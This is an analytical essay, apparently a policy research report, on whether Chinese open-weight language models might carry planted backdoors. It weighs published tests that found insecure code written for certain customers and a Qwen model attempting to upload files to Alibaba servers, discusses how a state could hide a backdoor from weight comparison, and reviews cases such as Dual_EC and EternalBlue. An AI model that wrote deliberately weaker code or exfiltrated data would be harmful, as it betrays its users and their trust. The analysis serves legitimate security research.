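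Hirundo then modified the model, and the gap disappeared. Hirundo works on the security of AI models, so it could use this result to advertise. It is unclear from the Russian article whether the gap closed because the American applications improved or because the Chinese ones got worse. Removing a bias also doesn't show how it arose, since retraining can weaken both accidental and planted biases.

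Hirundo's test is still the best designed of the three for this question, because both customers are defence contractors and only the country changes. Its result is also the only published one here that points directly to Americans being treated worse than Chinese users. However, most of the Chinese contractor's applications had vulnerabilities too.

### Chance and wording

Models give different answers to the same prompt, so some gaps between customers will appear by chance. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers in each setting, which allows a rough check. For the Tibetan control system, 68 answers (27.2%) were vulnerable. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250 answers, that is about 20 more than for a customer without a description.

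Even if the descriptions had no effect, about 1.5% of them would show a rise that large by chance, or about two of the 120. CrowdStrike presumably singled out the Tibetan control system because its increase was among the largest, so the 27.2% figure alone is weak evidence that the description had an effect.

The evidence for a general effect of Tibet is probably stronger. The total of 121 settings is consistent with CrowdStrike having combined each of eight places and groups with 12 kinds of customer, in which case about 3,000 answers involved Tibet. With that many answers, even a rise of two or three percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike described the effects of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong as statistically significant, but it did not publish the combined rates or say whether it had corrected for testing so many descriptions.

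Another language model graded the code in CrowdStrike's test for security. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. But code for a Tibetan bank may well contain the word "Tibet", and the grader could itself be biased by that word.

Booz Allen's samples are smaller. Its 1,016 scored runs would average fewer than eight for each combination of the five models and 27 descriptions. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the federal prompt may have had more runs, but it gave no margin of error for the 130% increase. A low starting score can also make a percentage increase look large.

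The Russian article on Hirundo's test gives no sample size. A gap between 70% and 59% would need roughly 145 applications per customer to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 20 applications each, the gap would be about two applications, which chance could easily produce.

Two companies tested Qwen3-Coder and both found worse code for American customers, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. This is the closest thing to a replication among these tests, though Booz Allen's published comparison did not include a Chinese customer. The reported effects, 130% and 19%, may be compatible because the companies measured different things. The average number or severity of flaws can double without much change in the share of applications that have at least one, especially when that share is already 59%.

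Even a real difference could come from the wording of the prompt rather than the customer's country. A model told to write for a federal agency might add audit logs, user roles and other features, and more features leave more room for mistakes. Under the same prompt, Claude's score fell by 18%, while the scores for DeepSeek and MiniMax rose by about that much or less. Nobody suspects Anthropic of using a hidden trigger to favour the US government, so changes of this size can evidently happen for innocent reasons.

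To account for this problem, Booz Allen included a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer and a local restaurant among its 27 descriptions. If Qwen's score also jumped for the restaurant, wording would be the obvious explanation. Booz Allen hasn't published those scores either.

### Censorship as the likely cause

CrowdStrike suggested that R1's insecure code was a side effect of political training, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write such code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have taught the model to respond negatively to subjects such as Falun Gong. The model might then behave badly in other ways when those subjects come up, including by writing worse code.

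CrowdStrike called this a possible case of emergent misalignment. In Betley's experiments the bad behaviour spread from code to conversation, whereas here it would have spread from politics to code. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike could not examine DeepSeek's training. A tester could check it by repeating the experiment on a version of R1 retrained to answer political questions. If the extra flaws disappeared along with the censorship, CrowdStrike's explanation would look much stronger.

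R1's refusals show that political training did affect how it handles programming tasks. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the whole program in its written reasoning, then refused in one line. Because CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, the refusals had to come from the model itself. So DeepSeek had already released, more or less openly, a model whose behaviour depends on who the code is for. The restriction applies to Chinese users as much as to foreigners.

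Booz Allen's refusal tests also suggest that the subject matters more than the user's nationality. It wrote programming requests from American agencies in two versions, one about China and one about Russia, such as building a tool to detect a Chinese or a Russian hacking group. Booz Allen wrote that the Chinese models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". Its chart contradicts the claim about refusals, since average refusal rates on the China-related tasks ranged from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax. But if the models did accept the Russian versions, they accepted security work for American agencies when it didn't concern China.

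One of MiniMax's answers shows how a content rule can lead to bad code without a refusal. When the model was asked for air-defence software, its reasoning cited a rule against assisting "military or warfare activities", but it wrote the program anyway. The code had more problems than usual, including six references to missing software components. The rule as MiniMax quoted it doesn't mention any country, so a PLA engineer who asked for the same program might get equally poor code.

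Censorship explains R1's results better than Qwen's. An administration tool for an American agency and an ordinary application for a defence contractor are not forbidden subjects in China. Political training may also have given Qwen a negative association with the US government. But then Kimi, which refused about a third of the politically sensitive tasks, should probably show some of the same effect, but its code for the federal agency was no worse than usual.

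### Files for a server in Beijing

Cohere's test raises the same question about data instead of code. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the task came from CTI-REALM, a set of security problems published by Microsoft. Qwen examined the machine it was running on before it tried the upload. Franzen (2026) reported in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the model wrote the detection rule as asked when Cohere's researchers repeated the prompt.

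Cohere then gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published its raw records and the script for repeating the test. One researcher who examined them concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to take users' data, The Indian Express reported.

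If the upload is left over from practice environments that saved files to Alibaba's cloud, it should happen about as often in China as anywhere else. The test used a standard malware problem, and a Chinese security team could give the model the same input. Cohere estimated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. A large Chinese state enterprise could therefore have as many. Its security staff might be less likely to notice them, since many Chinese companies send files to Alibaba's cloud every day.

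Deliberate attempts to collect foreign data would probably be rarer in Chinese sessions than in foreign ones, but comparing the two rates would take a lot of testing. If a model made one attempt in every 100,000 actions, a tester would need about a million actions in each country's setting to expect ten attempts. It would be easier to run the same exercise on an American model and see whether it completes commands with the addresses of American cloud companies. If it does, Qwen's behavior is more likely to be an accident of training as well.

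Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns about leaks from self-hosted models, and that warning applies to Chinese customers too. Cornelißen noted that by late October, users had downloaded the Qwen model from Hugging Face more than three million times and made many compressed versions of it.

### What each explanation predicts for Chinese users

The possible explanations for the code results make different predictions about customers in China, most of which nobody has tested in public.

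| Explanation | Code for a Chinese central government agency | Code for a Chinese operator in Tibet | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting of Americans | Normal | Normal | Qwen3-Coder did worse for American customers in two tests | R1 did worse for Tibet; many flaws were crude |
| Side effect of censorship | Normal, unless the work touches a forbidden subject | Worse | R1's flaws rose with Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong | A US federal agency is not a forbidden subject |
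| Prompt wording | Worse, if any mention of government lowers quality | Could go either way | Claude's score also changed under the federal prompt | Hirundo found a gap between two defence contractors |
| Chance | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | Samples are small or unpublished | Two companies found the same direction for Qwen3-Coder |

R1's worse code for some groups is most likely a side effect of censorship. Those groups are the ones Chinese censors care about most, and they include people and companies inside China. A planner who wanted to hurt foreigners would have no reason to sabotage a Tibetan control system, and a spy would gain nothing from a payment program that doesn't run.

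The small size of the effect is also evidence against sabotage. The context triggers that Huang and colleagues planted worked almost every time, whereas mentioning a Tibetan control system changed the outcome in about one in 12 of R1's answers. A careful saboteur might choose a weak effect because it is harder to notice, but would then have to rely on chance to produce a useful flaw in the right program.

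The evidence on Qwen3-Coder is more ambiguous. If Hirundo's sample was large enough, the model does write somewhat worse code for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Either deliberate targeting or differences in the training data could explain that. For example, a model trained on many reports of break-ins at American agencies, often with the vulnerable code attached, might associate American government work with such code. Its training data would include fewer such examples from Chinese agencies, which publish less about their own break-ins.

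A better experiment would give Qwen3-Coder the same tasks for an American central government agency, a Chinese one and a restaurant, in both English and Chinese, and then do the same with an American model. It would need about 400 answers for each customer to reliably detect a rise from 19% to 27%. Anyone with the hardware can run it, and Booz Allen may only need to publish results it already has.

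A clear gap in the Chinese agency's favour would show that foreigners get worse code, but not whether anyone intended it. Finding no gap would rule out only the most obvious triggers, because a saboteur who knew that American companies were running such tests would avoid a phrase as simple as "US federal agency" and choose the name of an obscure supplier or a secret key.

### How ordinary flaws change the planner's sums

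These tests also help show how much a planner would worry about sabotage being triggered by mistake in China. If models already write a lot of vulnerable code there, an occasional planted flaw would add little to the existing problem.

Suppose 1% of the billion daily requests assumed earlier for China, or 10 million, are for code. If R1's baseline of 19% applied to them, Chinese programmers would receive 1.9 million vulnerable answers a day without any sabotage. A backdoor that fired falsely once in a million requests would add ten. CrowdStrike chose tasks where security matters, so the real share of vulnerable answers is surely lower, but even 1% would mean 100,000 a day without sabotage.

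The comparison is imperfect because a planted flaw might follow a pattern that a rival could learn and search for. It also doesn't apply to agents that leak files. Cohere's upper limit of one upload attempt in 100,000 actions is far below 19%, so false firings of a leaking backdoor would be less likely to go unnoticed among ordinary accidents.

Accidental differences in how models treat customers also make sabotage easier to hide. If released models already write slightly worse code for some customers, a deliberate gap of a few points would look much the same. Beijing could blame the training process, and many outside researchers would find that believable, as they did after Cohere's test. Beijing would then have less reason to fear sanctions or lost customers.

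However, a gap small enough to pass for an accident is less useful to the saboteur. By Hirundo's figures, if the American contractor's applications had been no worse than the Chinese contractor's, a spy would still have found vulnerabilities in 59 out of 100, so sabotage would have added only 11 more.

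## Keeping clean copies at home

A planner who doesn't trust a trigger to spare Chinese users could switch those users to a clean copy of the model. Premise 2 of the restraint argument, that home and foreign users run the same weights, would then be false. Offices that switched would have no accidental activations, and a rival who found the trigger couldn't use it against them. Insecure code that the flawed model wrote abroad could still reach China in shared software, but most of the danger at home would be gone.

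The state could hand out a clean copy of the model, retrain the copies that Chinese offices already have, quietly warn the most sensitive agencies, or move its own work to a model it never releases. The cheaper methods tend to be harder to keep secret.

### A clean file for Chinese users

The crudest method would be to put different files on the Chinese and foreign download sites. Chinese developers usually publish on several sites at once. On 20 November 2026 Tencent put the weights of its Hy4 model on Hugging Face, Alibaba's Chinese hub ModelScope and two other sites, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Two weeks later Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on Hugging Face and ModelScope, according to 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*.

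Anyone could catch a swap by downloading a model from both hubs and comparing the hashes file by file. No published comparison seems to cover the main Qwen and DeepSeek releases, but anyone planning a swap would have to assume that somebody will make one.

Hashes can differ for innocent reasons. Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face lists a compressed 8-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose hashes differ from the original's. But if two supposedly identical versions didn't match, a tester could subtract one set of weights from the other to see where the developer had changed the model. Khilar's search for triggers requires both a suspect model and a clean original, so publishing a clean copy would help researchers find the backdoor.

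The planner would do better to distribute the clean file privately. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that American and West German intelligence secretly owned, sold secure machines to some governments and weakened ones to others. The planner could plausibly present the clean AI model as an edition for Chinese chips. Engineers already convert models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Alibaba runs Qwen4-35B-A3B for its cloud customers on chips of its own design, according to 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026). A difference between that edition and the public file would therefore not seem unusual.

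It would also be one release among hundreds. According to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, the research company SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them. So outsiders would often have no official test results to compare with the domestic edition's behaviour.

However, a foreign intelligence service that stole the private version could do the same subtraction. How much it could learn would depend on when the developer split the two versions. The cheap way to make both is to train one model almost to the end, save a copy for domestic users, and add the backdoor only to the export version. The difference between the two files would then contain little besides the backdoor.

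Training two models from scratch would hide the backdoor much better, because nearly all the weights would differ, but it would also double the computation. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and Chinese developers are short of computing power. A second run of that size for a secret model would be hard to explain to the engineers who schedule the chips.

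The clean file would also have to be ready on release day, because Shenzhen installed R1 only three weeks after DeepSeek published it. It is too late for older models, because China probably already has thousands of private copies, most of which presumably came from the public file.

### Retraining the copies already in use

A planner could try to repair those copies with further training. Researchers have found that fine-tuning removes some backdoors but not others, though they mostly didn't know the trigger. The planner knows the trigger, so could train the model to behave normally when it appears and then test whether the repair worked. Hirundo removed Qwen3-Coder's bias between American and Chinese customers, which suggests that a developer can change one specific behaviour after release.

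The hard part is getting the repair to users. The state could present it as an ordinary update, such as one that brings the model into line with new content rules. But any office that installed the update would have both the old and new weights. An employee or a foreign spy could compare them and would find that the update had changed the model's response to a few odd words unrelated to content rules.

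A repair made for one checkpoint also may not work on another. An office that has compressed its copy, or fine-tuned it on years of case files, may need a separate repair and new tests. Engineers could repair a shared provincial platform once, but they would have to visit every private server.

### A warning to a few agencies

Warnings need almost no computing. The state could tell the army, the grid operators and a few ministries to stop using a particular model without saying why.

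Each agency that a state warns about the sabotage is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each agency has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 agencies and 63% with 100, and a leak is practically certain with 1,000. The true risk per agency is unknown and would grow with time, but the arithmetic shows why a state could warn a handful of offices and not the whole government.

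Most government offices use the models for forms, hotlines and drafting, where a flaw would do little damage, so a few warnings could remove much of the home exposure that planners care about. Quiet warnings therefore threaten the restraint argument more than a separate file does, even though they might leak. They would work less well for code, because state enterprises and private companies across China use the models to write software, and planners couldn't warn them all.

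Foreign analysts might notice the agencies' response, because army procurement notices often name the model that a buyer wants. If DeepSeek disappeared from them a month after a new release, somebody would ask why. But organisations often switch models, usually because a better one has come out, so the disappearance would be weak evidence of sabotage.

A warning could also pass as routine if developers regularly send security notices before releasing a model. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model that August. Z.AI was concerned about what attackers might do with the model, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything else.

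### A flagship without weights

If a company doesn't publish a model's weights, there is no public file to compare. Alibaba launched its strongest model so far, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 without publishing the weights. It said it would release smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

Alibaba had also withheld Qwen3-Max in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. That was more than a year before the government proposed any export controls on model weights. A company that sells access to its best model has a commercial reason not to give it away. Withholding the latest flagship still looks like a change of course, because Alibaba had promised open weights for the previous one in July, as The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi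 K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* reported.

Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max to both foreign and Chinese customers through its cloud, so it isn't a domestic model either. As with any closed service, Alibaba could run different weights for the two groups. But a backdoor would be less useful in such a service than in a downloaded model, because the customers already send their data to Alibaba's servers.

Closed weights are also a problem for Chinese ministries that want to keep their documents on their own machines. Like American banks, they can't download Qwen4-Max. Alibaba could install the model privately for the state, but there is no public sign that it has done so. Without such an arrangement, the offices with the strictest data rules have a reason to stay with open models.

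New open models continue to appear, both small and large. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, and 东方财富网 reported that a compressed version runs on a single graphics card. A county office and a small American company can both afford such a card, and both would get the same file. Tencent's Hy4, a larger open model, has 770 billion parameters.

### The draft export rule

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

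According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban covers AI tools that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also covers high-performance agents used in such systems, and models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as services.

Exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of the strongest models. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it was "world-leading", which the ministries define as ranking in the global top ten. The ranking could be for performance, safety, training efficiency or amount of use, and ChinaTalk pointed out that the ministries don't say whose rankings count. It also said that no released Chinese model had reached the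 training threshold by 20 October, and that only four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8.

Kiến Thức reported that Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and came sixth in one coding ranking. It would probably qualify on both size and ranking. Future flagships will qualify too. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Hy4 and Qwen4-35B-A3B are far below the size limit, though a high enough ranking could still bring either under the rule.

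As written, the rule would do little to stop open releases. The Ministry of Commerce said it would not control technology that is already public, and that developers who want to publish a restricted model would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they reported it. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted the statement, in which the ministry also exempted foreign customers who use a restricted model over the internet. A Chinese company that installed such a model on servers abroad, however, would normally need a licence.

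The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the rule as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). One part, which requires exporters to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies, has applied since October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counted licensing model weights to a foreign user as a transfer that must be registered.

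### What the rule would separate

The bans on exporting government agents and models trained on core data matter most for the restraint argument, because they would create models that exist only in China and do some of the work where a flaw could cause the most harm.

But a model presented as domestic can be built on public weights. Japan's Rakuten presented its AI 3.0 as the country's largest model, but its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A Chinese ministry could similarly build a secret AI agent on public Qwen weights. An export ban would keep the agent in China, but the agent might well have the same flaws as the public weights. The ban would reduce the state's exposure only if the agent's developers had started from unreleased weights.

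The licence system could also change how foreigners get the largest models. If a foreign company receives the weights under a private contract, there may be no public file to compare them with, and the developer could give each customer a different version. ChinaTalk noted that the registration form asks for the recipient and the intended use, so the ministry would know who was getting each model. A saboteur would then know the target before planting the flaw, and no Chinese office would need to run the flawed version.

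Nothing indicates that the ministries intend this. ChinaTalk's reading is that they are collecting data so that they can decide what to license.

### Weaker cyber skills in public models

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot deliberately limited their recent models' ability to attack computer systems. Tencent trained Hy4 on defensive material, such as how to repair vulnerabilities, and left out material on exploiting them, according to IT之家. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

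These limits also apply at home, because a Chinese office that downloads Hy4 from ModelScope gets the same restricted model. The state might want a version with full attacking skills for its own hackers. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity organisation TeamT5, said that Beijing increasingly regards such skills as strategic assets. The state's hackers would then use different weights from foreigners, but ministries that draft documents and companies that write ordinary software would not need that version, so most of the exposure to sabotage at home would remain.

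### How far the restraint would weaken

Using separate models at home could weaken the restraint, because a flaw in the open models would then do the state less damage. If 80% of the potential domestic damage came from work that the state moved to weights foreigners don't have, its expected loss from a flaw in the open models would fall to a fifth. Even if officials closed the best models only to protect trade secrets, a saboteur a few years later would risk less damage at home.

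The evidence doesn't suggest that the changes so far are preparations for sabotage. The Ministry of Commerce said it wanted to stop dangerous tools from reaching people who would misuse them. Hackers had recently used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike. The ministry's stated reason may not be its real one, but it fits the rule's contents, which mostly concern strong or dangerous technology leaving China. Anyone who wanted foreigners to run flawed weights would also want them to keep downloading Chinese models.

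Beijing also seems undecided about how open its models should be. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that President Xi Jinping had called in July for both "open source and openness" and "security and controllability". He thought cyber threats to China's own interests might one day lead Beijing to favour control. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that China might come to find such models too dangerous to release.

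A state that closed its strongest models would face less risk at home from sabotaging its open ones, but it would also gain less. Foreigners who could download only the smaller models would probably use them for less important work, or use a rival's model instead, so the sabotage would reach fewer valuable targets.

The inequality therefore has to be worked out separately for each model. No foreigner has the weights of Qwen4-Max, so a flaw in them could reach foreign customers only through Alibaba's own service. Qwen4-35B-A3B is free to everyone, and the restraint on sabotaging it will depend on how much Chinese offices come to rely on it. If the ministries drop the automatic licence for open releases from the final rule, foreigners could lose access to the weights of the largest new Chinese models, those above the thresholds, while Chinese ministries continued to receive them.

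## Past cases where a state's own systems shared the weakness

Intelligence agencies have faced the same choice before, with software and encryption that their own governments used. The choice rarely arose in the Second World War. Germany protected its messages with the Enigma machine and American forces used a similar but separate machine, SIGABA, so the Allies could attack Enigma without putting their own messages at risk. In *Nobody But Us*, a 2017 essay for the Hoover Institution, Ben Buchanan contrasts that situation with today's, in which governments, companies and criminals around the world use the same operating systems, phones and encryption. An agency that leaves a Windows flaw unpatched so it can spy on a foreign army also leaves its own army's computers vulnerable.

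### The belief that nobody else can use the flaw

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's main electronic spying agency, has a principle for such cases called NOBUS ("nobody but us"). The agency aims to protect American communications from every interception method except those it thinks no other country can use. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement" to exploit. He thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness fixed.

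Buchanan describes a possible real case of this kind involving the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Many computers use the same large prime number for the exchange. By one estimate, an agency could spend several hundred million dollars on a machine that breaks one such prime a year. Breaking one particular prime would expose two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that connect offices and staff, and breaking another would expose about a fifth of encrypted web traffic. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether it has built such a machine. In other cases, the NSA's advantage is a secret key or knowledge of a flaw that nobody else has noticed.

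NOBUS is a judgement about *R*, the loss planners expect from a rival finding and using the weakness. Planners who think *R* is close to zero can let their own government depend on a flawed product without much worry. They may be wrong from the start, or a rival may catch up or steal the secret years later.

### A random-number standard with a suspected key

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards federal agencies follow, approved a method of generating them called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where mathematicians have defined a way to multiply a point by a whole number. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain how somebody could exploit it:

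1. The generator holds a secret number, *s*₁. It multiplies *Q* by *s*₁ and outputs 30 of the 32 bytes of the resulting point's *x*-coordinate.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s*₁, and the *x*-coordinate of that point becomes its next secret number, *s*₂.
3. Suppose an eavesdropper knows the number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The eavesdropper sees the 30 bytes, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the other two, and so recovers the point *s*₁*Q*.
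4. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d* × *s*₁*Q* = *s*₁*P*. Its *x*-coordinate is *s*₂, so the eavesdropper can now predict everything the generator will produce.

As far as anyone publicly knows, this attack is impossible without *d*, and working out *d* from *P* and *Q* would require breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. But whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have picked *d* first.

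Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the attack in 2007. In 2013 *The New York Times*, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. Buchanan treats the backdoor as established. He writes that the NSA became the "sole editor" of the specification and reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the generator in some of its products. The US government has never publicly confirmed that it holds *d*.

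If the suspicion is right, the NSA accepted some exposure at home, because federal agencies could buy certified products that used the generator. It limited that exposure by choosing a weakness that only someone with a secret key could exploit, whereas anyone who noticed a cruder flaw could have used it. The NSA also approves the encryption for classified networks, so it could keep the generator away from the most important secrets. Concern for American users may explain the secret key, but the NSA also had reason to want one to keep the intelligence to itself.

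### How an intruder changed the lock

Juniper's customers included AT&T, Verizon, NATO and the US government. In October 2008, the company added Dual_EC, with its own *Q*, to ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls. It later said this was safe because it had generated its own points and a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it.

Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found that the second generator never ran, because a programming error in the 2008 release skipped it. The same release lengthened a random value that the firewall sends when it sets up a VPN connection. The value went from 20 bytes, too few for an eavesdropper to carry out the attack, to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 needed. A laboratory checked ScreenOS against federal standards and certified it without noticing the skipped generator.

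In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and changed its *Q*, along with little else but the expected result of the software's self-test. Juniper distributed the altered code in its official releases until December 2015, and anyone who held the matching *d* could decrypt VPN traffic. To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a *Q* whose *d* they knew, and decrypted three connections from the recorded traffic alone.

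The intruder only had to "re-key the existing back door's lock", as the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in a passage Buchanan quotes, and didn't need to discover anyone's secret key. The mathematics meant to keep everyone else out now protected the intruder's access. Nobody without the new *d* could tell the altered generator's output from normal output, so Juniper's customers could not have found the change by testing.

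Nobody has proved who was behind the 2008 changes. Buchanan writes that people widely assume it was the NSA. Checkoway and colleagues say that, as far as they know, Juniper's own engineers made the changes, and that outsiders can't tell how the company generated its *Q* or whether anyone held the first *d*. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had insisted on the algorithm, and that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed the 2012 change on hackers linked to the Chinese government. If that is right, Chinese intelligence has taken over another state's backdoor, and has good reason to doubt that it could keep others out of a backdoor of its own.

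### A Windows flaw that the NSA kept

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. A hacker who had got into one machine on a network could use the tool to take over the others very quickly. The NSA used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report published in the Daily Herald and based partly on interviews with former employees. One of them called the intelligence it produced "unreal".

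NSA staff knew that the flaw also endangered American systems. Some officials discussed whether to reveal it to Microsoft. A former employee said that if a target discovered the tool and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". In the early years, NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target because the tool tended to crash the target's computer. The rule also reduced the risk to American systems, but only incidentally, by giving targets fewer chances to notice the tool.

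The NSA was betting that nobody else would find the flaw. The best public estimate of that risk comes from a 2017 study of a private collection of about 200 exploits, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year. At that rate, the chance that outsiders discover a given flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943<sup>5</sup>, or about 25%. This makes the NSA's bet look reasonable for one flaw, but the estimate leaves out the risk that someone steals the exploit, as happened with EternalBlue.

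In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools online. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. By May, hackers had built one of the tools, EternalBlue, into WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked the data on hundreds of thousands of computers, including those of British hospitals and the Russian Interior Ministry. The United States mostly escaped. The patch was already available, and the US military had replaced especially vulnerable software in the years since the NSA began using EternalBlue. Critics asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the tool in 2014, before those upgrades.

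NSA officials worried because US systems had the flaw too, but they disclosed it only after the tool that exploited it was stolen. By then, a former senior official told the Post, the tool had also lost much of its value for spying, so the agency gave up little by disclosing the flaw.

### A rule that asks about domestic reliance

American officials use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a previously unknown flaw or keep it secret. Barack Obama's administration reorganised the process in 2014, and the Trump administration published its charter in November 2017, after losses of hacking tools, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. An agency that discovers a flaw submits it to a board of officials from departments such as Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. Under the charter, these officials consider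 where and how widely people use the product and how much they rely on its security. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations.

The White House had published similar questions in 2014. Schneier quotes several of them in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, including one about the vulnerable system's use in the American economy and "national security systems" and another about how badly the government needs the intelligence. Officials who answer these questions are in effect working out the restraint inequality for each flaw. The departments that the flaw could harm have a vote, whereas the Chinese ministries might never hear about a planted flaw.

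Schneier also cites a claim by Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, that the government discloses 91% of the flaws it discovers. If that is accurate, domestic use of the flawed software may have stopped the agency from exploiting many flaws. But the figure doesn't measure how useful the disclosed flaws were, so the NSA could disclose 91 minor flaws and keep nine like EternalBlue.

The procedure also deals with flaws that somebody discovers. An agency that secretly planted one would probably not have to submit it.

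### What NotPetya cost Russia

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to more than 60 countries. It looked like ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, but victims had no way to recover their files. The White House blamed the Russian military in February 2018 and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six Russian hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* identifies them as officers of Russia's military intelligence agency.

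The attackers could identify each company before they acted, so they had the means to choose their targets. They had put a backdoor into updates of M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine. The security company ESET (2017) found that the backdoor collected the official identification number that every organisation doing business in Ukraine must have. ESET (2018) later confirmed that the outbreak began at companies with this backdoor.

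NotPetya then spread by itself. It used EternalBlue and also took passwords from the memory of infected machines, so even machines with Microsoft's patch were at risk, according to SmarterMSP. No publicly known check stopped it from entering Russian systems. Companies with offices in both Russia and Ukraine were an obvious path. The Russian steelmaker Evraz, for example, owned a large Ukrainian coking coal producer. TechCentral judged that Evraz and the state oil company Rosneft were probably collateral damage. Rosneft said the attack had hit its servers without affecting oil production, according to Fortune's *These Are the Known Targets in the Petya Ransomware Attack So Far* (2017).

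The only detailed estimate of Russia's losses is a rough one by Tom Johansmeyer, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative in March 2026. He started from the losses of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, which were 0.65% to 1% of their revenues. He applied those rates to Rosneft and the state bank Sberbank and got at least $880 million. He counted only 20% of that because the two Russian companies kept operating, and he admits the fraction is arbitrary. He then added an allowance for 18 smaller victims, which brought his estimate for Russia to $245 million, out of about $10 billion worldwide.

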